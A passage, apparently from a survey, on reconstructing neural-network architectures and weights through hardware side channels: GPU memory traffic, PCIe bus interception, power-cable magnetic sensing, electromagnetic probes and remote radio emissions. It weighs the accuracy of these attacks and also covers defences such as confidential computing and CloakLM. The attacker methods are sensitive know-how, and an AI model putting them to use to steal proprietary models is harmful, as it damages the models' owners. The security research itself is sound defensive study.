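This arithmetic depends on seeing every value that enters or leaves a layer. In *DeepSniffer* (2020), the published version of their 2019 study, Hu, Liang and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic on a GPU. Its caches absorb part of the traffic, its memory system shuffles addresses, and the cuDNN library adds reads and writes for temporary data, so the equations would start from the wrong totals. The team therefore identified each layer's type first, then estimated its size.

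For each GPU kernel, Hu and colleagues used six features:

- how long it ran
- how many bytes it read
- how many bytes it wrote
- the ratio of bytes read to bytes written
- the ratio of its input to its output, taking the previous GPU kernel's writes as the input
- how far back in the sequence the GPU had written the data it was reading.

These features are not enough to identify a GPU kernel in isolation from the kernels around it. Normalisation and ReLU, for example, both write as much data as they read. A classifier that considered each kernel separately misclassified about 30 per cent of them.

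Hu and colleagues improved on this by using the order in which designers normally arrange layers. A convolution often comes before normalisation, and ReLU usually follows. A fully connected layer rarely comes straight after a convolution, because two weighted sums in a row achieve little more than one. The researchers adapted a neural network from speech recognition, where software uses context in a similar way to work out an unclear word from the rest of the sentence. Their network looks for the most probable sequence of layers as a whole.

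They trained it on randomly generated networks, drawn from a set of 8,500, with measurements from an NVIDIA K40. They then tested it on well-known image classifiers. The error below is the normalised edit distance, so 0.02 means roughly one correction for every fifty layers:

| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.017 |
| VGG-16 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.068 |
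| Inception | 0.117 |
| NASNet-Large | 0.132 |

Context mattered most for complicated networks. It reduced the error from 0.18 to 0.065 on simple chains of layers, and from 0.5 to 0.104 on networks with branches and shortcuts. The method also tolerated some inaccuracy in the measurements. Random noise of 30 per cent in the read and write volumes raised the error on the randomly generated networks from 0.08 to 0.16.

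However, the random training networks followed the same conventions as the test networks, with layers in the usual order, such as a convolution, then ReLU, then sometimes pooling. The recovery model would probably make more errors on a network that broke these conventions, since it would tend to predict the familiar sequence instead of the real one.

Hu and colleagues found the connections between layers by matching the addresses that one layer wrote with the addresses that later layers read. They estimated layer sizes by starting from the ReLU layers. Over 98 per cent of a ReLU's reads miss the cache, so nearly all its input crosses the memory bus, where the attacker can measure it. A ReLU's output is the same size as its input, so this measurement also gives the output size of the layer before and the input size of the layer after. The estimated sizes were up to 98 per cent accurate for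 most layer types, but less accurate for fully connected layers, which are small enough for the cache to hide much of their traffic.

Even a correct size fits several sets of dimensions. For example, 802,816 output values could form a 56×56 grid with 256 channels or a 112×112 grid with 64. Hu and colleagues' equations for a convolution also leave out the number of weights, which was useful for AlexNet. Without it, a 3×3 kernel with one row of padding on each side fits just as well as a 5×5 kernel with two. Maia and colleagues object that the method picked dimensions from preset lists. If so, the low error rates apply to the sequence of layers, and the dimensions are much less certain.

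The recovered architectures still improved adversarial attacks. Images crafted on substitute models with these architectures fooled the target model about three times as often as the best images crafted without them.

The experiments used PyTorch with cuDNN. Compilers that fuse several operations into one GPU kernel make the layers harder to recover. *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2024) targets networks optimised by TVM, one such compiler. Its method first predicts which operations each fused kernel contains, then reconstructs the layers from them. Fusion therefore changes the patterns an attacker must learn but does not remove them.

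### When the bus carries the weights

Before a separate graphics card can run a network, the CPU must send it the weights, the input and the GPU kernels over the PCIe connection. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2021) recorded this unencrypted traffic and reconstructed complete networks from it. They considered companies that sell customers a machine with a private model inside. Even if the machine's software is well protected, the customer can open the case and monitor the connection.

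The traffic contained the weights, the machine code of each GPU kernel, and the commands that launched it. These commands included hyperparameters. The traffic did not include the layer types, because the CPU deals with those before it sends anything to the GPU. However, Zhu and colleagues found that each type of layer used its own GPU kernel. They ran networks whose layers they knew, recorded the machine code for each layer type in a database, and later looked up the target's code there.

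Most of the work was interpreting the recording. NVIDIA does not publish the format of its GPU commands, so the researchers had to reverse-engineer it. A single image generated millions of packets, many of which arrived out of order, and only 1 to 2 per cent were useful.

Zhu and colleagues tested a small digit classifier, a VGG and a ResNet on three NVIDIA cards, from the basic GT 730 to the RTX 2080 Ti. Reconstruction took between 5 and 17 minutes. The copies had the same hyperparameters and weights as the originals, and the same accuracy on 10,000 test images.

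Zhu and colleagues recovered the weights by copying them as they crossed the connection, whereas Hua and Hu inferred a layer's size from how the chip used memory. Copying the weights is strictly interception rather than a side channel. It avoids the statistical errors of the other methods and the difficulty of recovering weights from a chip's emissions, but encryption stops it. The attacker must also be recording at the right time, because a language model's weights normally cross the connection once, when the server starts.

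### What confidential computing hides

NVIDIA's confidential computing, available on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, closes this route. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), it encrypts data and GPU kernels as they cross the PCIe connection, as well as NVLink traffic between GPUs in the same protected group. It also blocks access by the hypervisor, the software that a cloud operator uses to divide a server among customers.

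The weights are still unencrypted inside the GPU's own memory. Access controls prevent unauthorised programs from reading them, but Jain and colleagues warn that physical probing or a firmware flaw could bypass these controls. Encrypting this memory as well would slow the GPU too much, because it reads the weights on every pass through the network. Probing is harder than it was on the K40, because current data-centre GPUs have their memory in the same package as the processor instead of in separate chips on the circuit board.

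Encrypting a transfer does not hide when it happens or roughly how large it is, so an observer of the PCIe connection could still estimate a model's size from the amount of traffic while it loads.

Traffic volume can reveal more if the observer sees the memory bus itself. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) describes an attack on the bus between an accelerator and the memory that holds its weights. The attack uses only a trace of bandwidth use over time, without addresses or data. One model finds the boundaries between layers in this trace, and another estimates each layer's dimensions. On a modern GPU, though, the equivalent bus is inside the package.

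Power is the most accessible remaining signal, because encrypting the links does not change the arithmetic in each layer. It is an open question how accurately an attacker could recover an architecture under confidential computing, because the bus experiments all predate its use on GPUs.

The protection adds roughly 10 to 20 per cent delay, according to Jain and colleagues, who say that most models run without it. It can protect at most one rack of GPUs, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, and does not cover the Ethernet or InfiniBand networks that connect racks. If a model also runs on a machine without the protection, the data on that machine is exposed.

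### Moving the weights around

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM, a software defence for language models on rented hardware, to address these gaps. It is meant for cases where the model's owner trusts the server's software but not everyone with access to the surrounding equipment. PyTorch normally loads layers in order and stores each in a continuous stretch of memory, so someone who copies the raw memory can use this regularity to reconstruct the model. CloakLM instead loads the layers in random order and scatters each layer's two-megabyte pages across the GPU's memory. The GPU keeps a private map of the pages, so the model runs as before. CloakLM also fills spare capacity on the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying memory through it.

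In the first test of CloakLM, the attacker had a full copy of the GPU's memory and knew the model's architecture. The attacker tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. Without the defence, this recovered up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model, or 16 of its layers, in about eight hours. With the defence, the attacker could not recover even 64 megabytes in the same time.

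The test against Hermes was weaker. Jain and colleagues had no equipment to monitor a real connection, so they recorded transfers in software and simulated the packets. They targeted a small network that sorted images into two classes. Shuffling the layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

The main cost is a slower start:

| Model | Added loading time from extra traffic | Time to scatter the pages |
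|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.1 s | 1.6 s |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters | 16.1 s | 1.6 s |
| Qwen 3 mixture-of-experts, 30 billion parameters | 35.5 s | 3.0 s (two GPUs) |

Jain and colleagues measured no added delay in the model's answers once it was running. An operator can also scatter the pages again periodically, in case an attacker watches long enough to learn the arrangement. Performance was stable when this happened once every 1,500 steps, and fell when it happened more often.

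The extra traffic is the least convincing part of the defence. It increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which would not deter an attacker who has hours. Jain and colleagues also expect it to obscure the real transfers, but *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) argues that attackers can easily filter out such noise with targeted measurements and statistics. That paper is about accelerators rather than PCIe traffic, but averaging repeated measurements should work on either.

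Shuffling is harder to undo, but it changes the order of the weights, not their values. Jain and colleagues tested attacks designed for the normal layout. An attacker who knew about CloakLM might sort the pieces by size or by the statistics of their values, but the researchers did not try this. They say they aim to make theft more expensive, not impossible.

CloakLM does not try to hide the architecture. Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows it, since earlier work had shown several ways to infer it, and they leave timing and power measurements out of scope. With CloakLM, the GPU still runs the same kernels in the same order on the same amount of data, so measuring their duration or power draw would give much the same trace as without it.

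## 2019 to 2022: a magnetic sensor on the power cable reconstructs deep networks

Researchers first used power and electromagnetic signals to reconstruct networks on chips much simpler than GPUs.

### Counting neurons on a microcontroller

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues studied microcontrollers, the small processors inside fitness trackers and smart-home devices. They opened the chip's package, placed a probe next to the chip and recorded its electromagnetic field while it ran networks made only of fully connected layers. The published version, *CSI NN* (2019), added a seven-layer convolutional network.

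A microcontroller of this kind computes a layer one neuron (one output value) at a time. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and applies the activation function to the sum. Multiplications and activation functions look different in a trace, so Batina and colleagues could count the neurons by eye. In one trace, a pattern of 20 multiplications followed by a ReLU repeats 50 times, which indicates a layer of 50 neurons with 20 inputs each.

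The activation functions also took different amounts of time. On the simpler of the two chips, ReLU took about 6 microseconds and softmax, which turns a network's final outputs into probabilities, took 814. Tanh and sigmoid, two S-shaped functions, had similar averages of 185 and 189 microseconds. But their fastest times were 52 and 152 microseconds respectively, so an attacker could tell them apart by timing many different inputs.

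The boundaries between layers were harder to find because the same pattern continues across them. The researchers tested whether a neuron's multiplications matched the network's inputs or the outputs of neurons they had already recovered. This test requires known inputs and many repeated measurements.

*SCA Strikes Back* (2022), a retrospective on this work, notes that other researchers have since applied the attack in various settings. A GPU, however, computes many neurons at once, so an attacker cannot count them one by one. Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021), in *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU*, add that GPU traces are noisy, that interruptions shift the same operation to a different time in each run, and that details of the GPU's low-level code may not be public. Networks on GPUs are also much larger, and Batina and colleagues had left complex convolutional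 networks to future work.

Parallel computation does help the attacker in one way. Thousands of cores work on the same layer at once, so the chip's total current rises and falls with each layer. An attacker can detect these changes at the power cable without opening the chip.

### From the power cable to a list of layers

Maia and colleagues measured the magnetic field around the GPU's power cable with a sensor that cost about $3 and took 47,000 measurements a second. The probes in earlier electromagnetic attacks cost more than $1,500. The attacker sends the network one batch of inputs and must know their size, but does not need to know their contents or see the network's outputs.

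The batch has to be large, partly because of the sensor's low sampling rate. In the earlier example of a 3×3 convolution on 64 images, the convolution lasts 24 milliseconds, long enough for about 1,100 measurements, and the activation after it lasts 0.82 milliseconds, long enough for 39. With one image, the activation would last only about 13 microseconds. The sensor takes a measurement every 21 microseconds, so the trace might miss it. A small batch also leaves much of the chip idle, which weakens the signal. Maia and colleagues found that 64 to 96 images were enough for networks that classify full-size photographs.

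The first step is to label every measurement with a layer type. The signal level differs between types and drops sharply between layers. Maia and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence in order and carries information along it, to assign the labels. It read 128 measurements at a time, or 2.7 milliseconds of the trace, both forwards and backwards, so it could use the measurements before and after each one to choose its label. Hu and colleagues used the order of GPU kernels in a similar way.

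The software then applies simple rules to clean up the result. It merges neighbouring stretches with the same label, removes pooling that appears before an activation, and removes any activation that lasts longer than the convolution before it. These rules correct common errors by assuming a conventional design, so they would introduce errors if a network actually pools before its activation or has two convolutions in a row with nothing between them.

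### Making neighbouring layers fit

The list of layers still lacks hyperparameters. To recover them, Maia and colleagues trained a separate small network for each combination of layer type and hyperparameter, such as the stride of a convolution. Each network received the durations of two stretches of the trace, one for the layer and one for the next layer, along with the average signal level in a series of equal time windows within each stretch. For a convolution, the second stretch helps show the size of the output.

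These estimates contain errors, and they often contradict each other. One layer may appear to produce a grid 111 values wide while the next appears to receive one 113 wide. Maia and colleagues resolved such conflicts with an integer program, a method that searches for the best set of whole numbers that satisfies a list of rules. If x* is the original estimate of a hyperparameter and x is its corrected value, the program chooses the values of x that

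minimise the sum of (x − x*)² over all hyperparameters in the network.

The program thus changes the estimates as little as possible, and one large change costs more than several small ones. The corrected values must follow five rules:

- The first layer's input has the known size.
- Each layer's output has the same size as the next layer's input.
- A convolution's output is no larger than its input.
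- A convolution's kernel has an odd width.
- A convolution's dimensions satisfy the equation below.

output = (input + 2 × padding − dilation × (kernel − 1) − 1) ÷ stride + 1, rounded down

Input and output are the grid widths. Dilation is the spacing between the points the kernel samples, and is usually 1. With a dilation of 1 and no padding, this is the equation used to identify AlexNet's first layer from its memory traffic.

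Suppose the first convolution has an input 224 wide, a kernel of 7, padding of 3 and a stride of 2, as in a standard ResNet. The equation gives (224 + 6 − 6 − 1) ÷ 2 + 1 = 112.5, which rounds down to 112. Now suppose that the estimates for the kernel, padding and stride are correct, but those for this layer's output and the next layer's input are 111 and 113. These two widths must be equal, and the program compares the cost of the possible corrections:

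| Kernel | Padding | Shared width | Cost of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 112 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 111 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 113 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 113 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

The smallest correction, which is also the right one, changes each width by one and leaves the kernel and padding alone. Finding it required the next layer's estimate, because with only the estimate of 111 for this layer's output, the program could have changed either the width to 112 or the padding to 2, each a change of 1.

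The program guarantees a valid network, but not necessarily the correct one. If both widths had been estimated at 109, the smallest correction would be a padding of 1 and a width of 110, which also satisfies the equation. The program also misses errors that are consistent with each other. A kernel of 5 with padding of 2 gives the same output width as a kernel of 7 with padding of 3, so if the estimators returned one pair instead of the other, the program would not correct the error.

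Maia and colleagues fixed the stride and dilation at their estimated values, because treating them as unknowns would make the equation nonlinear and the problem much harder to solve. Fixing them is reasonable for common designs, where the stride is nearly always 1 or 2. With both fixed, standard software can solve the program for more than 1,000 hyperparameters at once.

### How accurate the reconstructions were

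The training set had 500 networks, most of them apparently generated at random, along with variants of VGG and ResNet. They had 4 to 512 layers, counting activation, pooling and normalisation layers separately. The 64 test networks included random designs, small networks, ResNets and recurrent networks built from LSTM layers, which process sequences.

On an NVIDIA Titan V, the classifier labelled 96.8 per cent of measurements correctly. This average hides large differences between layer types, shown here by F1 score:

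| Layer type | Share of measurements | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.5% | 0.995 |
| Convolution | 75.1% | 0.994 |
| Addition (joins a shortcut) | 3.8% | 0.989 |
| Normalisation | 8.0% | 0.954 |
| ReLU | 4.8% | 0.911 |
| Fully connected | 1.8% | 0.846 |
| Max pooling | 0.7% | 0.806 |
| Tanh | 0.8% | 0.648 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.6% | 0.646 |
| ELU | 0.5% | 0.594 |
| Sigmoid | 1.5% | 0.588 |
| Average pooling | 0.1% | 0.499 |

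If every layer type counted equally, the average F1 score would be 0.79. The classifier was weakest on short, rare layers, particularly the less common activation functions. (Leaky ReLU and ELU are variants of ReLU that treat negative numbers differently.)

After the clean-up, the recovered sequence of layers was exactly right for 40 of the 64 test networks. The mean normalised edit distance across all 64 was 0.118. Since those 40 networks had a distance of zero, the other 24 must have averaged about 0.31, or nearly one correction for every three layers. The method therefore tended either to recover the whole sequence or to make many mistakes, and an attacker would not necessarily know which had happened.

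The hyperparameter estimators were 96 to 97 per cent accurate on 1,804 convolutions, but small error rates add up in a deep network. If each estimate of kernel width has a 97 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, a network with 50 convolutions would have all its kernel widths estimated correctly only about 22 per cent of the time. The integer program is meant to repair some of these errors, but Maia and colleagues do not report hyperparameter accuracy after the correction. Their detailed results cover kernel width, stride, padding, and input and output size, but they give no separate figure for the number of channels. The equation for output width does not include the number of channels, so it cannot correct errors in that number.

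As another test, Maia and colleagues trained the reconstructed networks and compared their accuracy with that of the originals. On a standard set of small photographs, the copies of six ResNet and VGG networks came within two percentage points of the originals. The AlexNet copies scored about 85 per cent, while the original scored 81.7. An exact copy trained in the same way should score about the same as the original, and the gap was similar on all four GPUs, so the AlexNet reconstructions probably differed from the original in some way. Even similar accuracy is weak evidence of a match, because many different architectures perform about equally well on an easy task.

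Better evidence comes from four less common networks for recognising handwritten digits, none of which was in the training set. Maia and colleagues reconstructed each one, trained the copy and used it to craft adversarial images. For one convolutional network, images from the copy fooled the target in 87.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 88.4 per cent for images from a network with exactly the right architecture and only 22 to 24 per cent for images from the other three architectures. The copy must have matched the target closely in the respects that matter for this attack. The other digit networks are a less clear test, because images from mismatched architectures sometimes fooled them nearly as often.

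### When the target GPU is different

An attacker would normally profile a GPU of the same model as the target, but not the same physical card. Maia and colleagues trained the classifier on one GTX 1080 and tested it on another, in a machine with a different CPU and memory. The classifier labelled 94.5 per cent of measurements correctly, so manufacturing differences between the two cards mattered little.

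They also tested what happens if the attacker does not know the target's model. For each of six NVIDIA cards, they trained on the other five, then repeated the test with all six in the training data:

| Target card | Accuracy without the target in training | Accuracy with the target in training |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 960 | 61.3% | 96.5% |
| MSI 1060 | 77.4% | 88.6% |
| MSI 1070 | 83.4% | 93.4% |
| MSI 1080 | 87.1% | 91.7% |
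| EVGA 1080 | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| GTX 1080 | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The range of 61.3 to 93.9 per cent overstates how adaptable the method is, because three of the six cards are versions of the 1080. When the researchers left out one of these, the training data still included the other two. Accuracy on the other three models ranged from 61.3 per cent for the GTX 960, the oldest of them, to 83.4 per cent.

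All these tests kept the operating system, CUDA (NVIDIA's programming platform) and machine-learning framework the same. Maia and colleagues acknowledge that a software update can change the signal and treat the software version as part of what the attacker must match. They did not measure how much an update would reduce accuracy.

### What the signal does not reveal

The signal depends on which operation the GPU is running and how much data it processes. Maia and colleagues found that the values in that data made no visible difference, so an attacker can use any input but cannot recover the weights this way.

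The trace also does not show where each layer's input comes from. The method assumes data flows through the layers in sequence, and it cannot handle networks with complicated branches. In a ResNet, the classifier can detect the addition at the end of a shortcut, but the attacker must infer where the shortcut began from the usual design. Hu and colleagues could trace such connections from memory addresses, which an external sensor cannot measure. An edit distance of zero in the magnetic experiments therefore means the layers are correct and in order, but the connections between them may still be wrong.

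The integer program is similarly limited because it assumes that a convolution never enlarges its grid. It therefore fails on networks that shrink an image and then expand it again, as many image-editing networks do. Maia and colleagues suggest splitting such a network where the expansion begins and solving each half separately, but they did not test this. They also did not test attention layers, so their results do not cover transformers.

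The target must also be running a trained network rather than training one. Training adds a backward pass, in which the GPU computes how to adjust the weights, and the classifier has no labels for these operations. Maia and colleagues think an attacker could isolate the forward passes and combine many of them, which might even improve accuracy. Some features would remain hidden, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and leaves no trace when the finished network runs.

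The sensor must be within millimetres of the cable. Several GPUs in one machine did not interfere with each other if their cables were more than seven millimetres apart. Xiao and colleagues later avoided the need for a close sensor with ModelSpy, which uses radio emissions received several metres away.

### Hiding the layers

An operator cannot detect a passive sensor by looking for unusual software activity, so Maia and colleagues looked for ways to make the signal less useful. The simplest is to process one input at a time, which weakens the signal and shortens the time each layer runs, but loses the efficiency of large batches. Another is to use unusual software whose GPU kernels the attacker has never profiled, although this protects the network only until the attacker obtains a copy of the software.

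Maia and colleagues tested two other defences. In the first, the GPU runs extra convolution, normalisation or pooling layers at various points on a copy of the data, then discards the results. The classifier still labelled these operations correctly, but it could not tell which ones contributed to the network's answer, so the reconstructed architecture was wrong, though they do not say by how much.

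This defence increases running time in proportion to the work added. Pairing every convolution with a dummy of the same size would double the time spent on convolutions. Dummy layers that need less computation would add less time, but an attacker who knew about the defence might be able to rule some of them out. The extra operations would probably also have to stay the same in every run, because otherwise an attacker could compare several traces and keep only the layers that appeared in all of them.

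The second defence runs another program on the GPU alongside the target network. A stress test that kept the GPU constantly busy distorted the signal completely. Maia and colleagues then increased the background load gradually on a GTX 1080, where the target network used between 10 and 45 per cent of the GPU's capacity. Light background activity had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy dropped as the load approached 35 per cent and fell below half at 45 to 50 per cent.

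To hide a network this way, an operator must therefore run meaningless work that uses about as much of the GPU as the network does. This also consumes more power and may shorten the GPU's life. A GPU that already runs several programs at once might get some of this protection without extra work. However, the researchers trained their classifier only on clean traces and did not test whether training on traces with background activity would restore its accuracy.

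### Recognising a network on the Jetson Nano

Two studies of NVIDIA's Jetson Nano used much finer measurements. Chmielewski and Weissbart removed the heatsink, placed a probe above the chip and, for their main analysis, recorded up to a billion measurements a second, about 20,000 times the rate of the sensor on the power cable. The Nano's GPU has only 128 cores, and their main test network had two convolutional and four fully connected layers.

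They inspected the traces by eye, as Batina and colleagues had done. When they increased the number of fully connected layers from four to six, each new layer appeared as a separate peak. Horváth and colleagues caution that counting layers this way often fails on GPUs, because so much of the computation runs in parallel.

Layers with more neurons took longer to run because they needed more multiplications than 128 cores can do at once. A fully connected layer with 400 inputs and 100 neurons, for example, needs 40,000. Chmielewski and Weissbart varied one layer from 30 to 100 neurons and averaged 50 traces at each size. The running time rose roughly linearly with the number of neurons, but the measurements were too noisy to detect a difference of one neuron, so they could only estimate the layer's width.

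They could also distinguish activation functions, provided they knew how many values the function processed. For 4,704 values, ReLU took 33.5 microseconds on average, tanh 36.0, sigmoid 43.3 and softmax 124.5. The differences between the first three are smaller than the 21 microseconds between measurements in the power-cable experiments. Larger batches make activations last longer, but these functions all read and write the same amount of data, so their durations stay similar if memory speed is the limiting factor. This probably explains part of the confusion between activation functions on the Titan V.

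Chmielewski and Weissbart left recovering the hyperparameters of convolutions to future work. They later joined Horváth, Batina and Yarom on *CNN Architecture Extraction on Edge GPU*, which set an easier task with larger networks. The attacker knows that the Nano is running one of 15 popular image classifiers and only has to identify which one. Seven are versions of EfficientNet, four are MobileNets, three are DenseNets and one is NASNet.

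The team created eight copies of each network with different random weights, using five for training and three for testing. A small convolutional network trained on the traces identified the right architecture in 99 per cent of 900 test traces. Each decision needed only one trace, recorded while the target processed one small image. The test copies had new weights, so the classifier must have recognised the architecture rather than a particular trained model.

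The conditions favoured the attack, however. The team profiled and attacked the same device, and set its GPU to 76 megahertz, less than a tenth of the 900 megahertz maximum that Chmielewski and Weissbart give. The low speed makes each operation last longer and easier to see. The networks were also easy to tell apart. The three DenseNets produced similar patterns but had clearly different run times. NASNet took about as long as one of the EfficientNets, but its signal often fell almost to zero.

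The 99 per cent accuracy is therefore not comparable with the 40 exact sequences out of 64 that Maia and colleagues recovered. An attacker needs just under 4 bits of information to pick out one of 15 equally likely networks, but about 42 bits to find one configuration among the 5.4 trillion possible for VGG-16.

The Nano team suggests that an attacker could extend their approach by profiling individual layers. To demonstrate this, they took a network of three fully connected layers, removed one layer or activation at a time, and compared the traces to locate the boundaries between layers. However, they already knew the network's structure. Reconstructing an unfamiliar network would require profiles of every likely layer type in many sizes.

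## From 2022: radio emissions read from metres away

Maia and colleagues had to place their magnetic sensor within millimetres of the GPU's power cable. GPUs also emit radio waves, which travel much further and pass through most walls. Since 2022, two teams have used these waves to infer the layers of neural networks running on computers metres away.

### How memory traffic changes a radio signal

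The memory on a graphics card runs on a clock, an electrical signal that switches billions of times a second. The clock radiates some of its energy as radio waves, and regulations limit how strong these waves may be at any one frequency. Manufacturers comply by making the clock's frequency drift slightly, which spreads the energy over several megahertz but does not remove it.

Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Graphics Peeping Unit*, found that the strength of one such emission changes with the amount of data the GPU reads and writes. An AM radio station works in much the same way, by varying the strength of a steady radio wave to match the sound it broadcasts. In simplified form:

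radio signal = steady emission × memory activity

Layers move different amounts of data at different speeds, so the strength of the signal changes from one layer to the next. An observer with an antenna therefore gets a rough record of the memory traffic without tapping the memory bus, although the record contains no addresses.

Zhan and colleagues used the emission to identify which of 50 websites a browser was displaying, with 89.1 per cent accuracy on an NVIDIA RTX 3060 at distances of up to a metre. They did not study neural networks. They could detect a related emission from the memory clock six metres away, the longest distance their office allowed. A concrete wall 15 centimetres thick left about a seventh of that emission's power at worst, and a plaster wall left about three quarters.

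### Reading layers by eye from two metres

The emission that follows memory traffic appeared in these tests only when someone had fixed the GPU's speed settings. In 2022, Liang, Zhan and colleagues reported in *CLAIRVOYANCE* that running a neural network has the same effect as fixing those settings, because the GPU switches to a high speed and stays there. They were the first to try to recover a network's architecture from a GPU's far-field emissions.

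The researchers recorded an RTX 2080 from two metres away, first with nothing in between and then through a 16-centimetre drywall partition. The layers were hard to see in the raw signal, but the clock's frequency drifts in a repeating pattern that an attacker can learn from a similar card. Reversing the drift mathematically gathered the scattered energy back into a narrow band, where it stood out from the noise.

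They then read the traces by eye. A convolution begins with strong spikes, continues in an arc and ends with a gap, while a fully connected layer looks even throughout. They used these features to locate the convolutions and fully connected layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with and without the wall. ReLU and pooling layers were too short to recognise. They inferred a pooling layer after VGG-16's second convolution because the third convolution took only about half as long, and they assumed that a ReLU followed each convolution because designers usually put one there.

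Liang and colleagues estimated each convolution's hyperparameters from its duration. For one input size, a 3×3 convolution with a stride of 1 lasted an average of 14,192 measurements with 32 output channels, 27,479 with 64 and 52,760 with 128. The duration nearly doubles each time the number of channels doubles, as their estimate predicts. With a stride of 2, however, the convolution lasted 9,658 measurements with 32 channels and 10,047 with 64. These durations typically varied by 271 and 143 measurements respectively, so an attacker could not reliably tell the two apart from a single trace. The researchers suggest combining several runs when this happens. They also assume that the attacker can narrow the input size and hyperparameters to a short list of common values.

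Liang and colleagues call their results preliminary. They report no overall accuracy, and they already knew the structure of the two standard networks they tested. The experiment therefore shows that long layers are visible from two metres away, but not that an attacker could reconstruct an unfamiliar network.

### How ModelSpy reduces the recording

Xiao and colleagues automated this work in a system called ModelSpy. Their receiver and antenna fit in a 20-litre backpack and were one metre from the computer in the main tests. They recorded signals at around 5 gigahertz, although the memory clocks of all five test cards ran above 6 gigahertz. The same pattern appeared throughout the range from 5 to 6 gigahertz. They explain that sudden changes in memory activity spread the signal over a wide band, and that other parts of the card, such as its voltage regulators, also emit radio waves. They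 did not isolate the part that produced the signal at 5 gigahertz.

The receiver took 8 million measurements a second. ModelSpy averages every 800 of them into one value, which leaves 10,000 values a second, or one for each tenth of a millisecond. This is enough because the information about layers is in the strength of the radio wave, which changes far more slowly than the wave itself. In the earlier example, the 24-millisecond convolution would still cover about 240 values, and the activation after it would cover eight. Averaging also reduces noise, making the random error about 28 times smaller if the errors in the 800 measurements are independent.

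The reduction removes short events, such as the microsecond gaps between GPU kernels, so it works best when each layer lasts a long time. Xiao and colleagues always ran large batches of 64 to 784 inputs, and their average recording lasted 0.12 seconds, or about 1,200 values. If running time were proportional to batch size, a network that took 0.12 seconds with 64 images would take about two milliseconds with one, leaving around 20 values for the whole network. The real time would be somewhat longer, because a GPU is less efficient with small batches. One of the paper's main examples is an attack on a self-driving car, whose computer may process only a few images at a time, but Xiao and colleagues did not report results for such small batches.

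### Training on memory traces first

ModelSpy's recovery model needs training traces labelled with the running layer at every moment. Radio recordings are slow to label because the receiver is separate from the GPU and has no record of when each layer starts. NVIDIA's profiling software can record a GPU's memory reads and writes and the running layer at the same time, so Xiao and colleagues could collect labelled memory traces automatically on their own machines.

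Memory activity causes much of the variation in the radio signal, so a memory trace rises and falls at nearly the same times. The two differ in detail, since computation and other hardware also affect the emissions, and the memory trace is smoother. The researchers added random noise to the memory traces, trained the recovery model on them, and then trained it further on a much smaller set of radio recordings. The attacker needs the profiling software only for training, not on the target machine.

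The researchers created 2,820 architectures and divided them at random:

| Purpose | Architectures | Type of trace |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training | 2,300 | Memory activity |
| Second stage of training | 260 | Radio |
| Testing | 260 | Radio |

They ran each architecture ten times on each of five consumer cards, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti, for a total of 141,000 runs. The networks had 2 to 152 layers and included convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers.

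The recovery model is a transformer, so it can use the whole trace to label each moment. The model that Maia and colleagues trained could use only 2.7 milliseconds at a time. After labelling the layers, ModelSpy uses 11 small estimators for their hyperparameters. Each makes an estimate at every time step within a layer, and ModelSpy keeps the most common value.

### How accurate the reconstructions were

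At one metre, ModelSpy labelled 97.6 per cent of time steps correctly and estimated 94.0 per cent of hyperparameters correctly. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues adapted the power-cable method to radio signals by adding their own noise removal. The adapted method labelled 87.1 per cent of time steps correctly, and its hyperparameter accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than ModelSpy's.

The researchers also trained ModelSpy without the memory traces, on the same 260 radio architectures as the adapted method, and its layer segmentation accuracy was 92.5 per cent. About half of the ten-point improvement therefore came from a better recovery model, and the rest from the memory traces. The traces improved hyperparameter accuracy more, from 86.2 per cent to about 94.

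The recovered layer sequences were less accurate than the segmentation figure suggests. Their normalised edit distance averaged 0.14, or about one correction for every seven layers. The adapted method averaged 0.49. Its original version had averaged 0.118 with the magnetic sensor, although on different networks and cards, so much of its accuracy seems to have depended on a clean signal.

Deep networks were the hardest to recover:

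| Network family | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.046 |
| VGG | 0.079 |
| BERT (a transformer for analysing text) | 0.093 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.20 |

ResNet-101 has about 340 layers, counting normalisation, activation and addition layers separately. At an edit distance of 0.20, an attacker would have to make nearly 70 corrections to the recovered list of layers. Xiao and colleagues say this network runs in about a tenth of a second, which gives ModelSpy about 1,000 values, or an average of three per layer.

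Hyperparameter accuracy was above 89.6 per cent for convolutional and transformer layers, 84.2 per cent for fully connected layers and 78.3 per cent for LSTMs, which consist of many short GPU kernels. The paper does not report how many networks ModelSpy recovered perfectly. If each hyperparameter had a 94 per cent chance of being right and errors were independent, ModelSpy would perfectly recover a small network with 20 hyperparameters about 29 per cent of the time.

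Xiao and colleagues also trained copies of four reconstructed image classifiers, and the copies' accuracy was within about one percentage point of the originals'. As with the magnetic experiments, this is weak evidence that the architectures matched.

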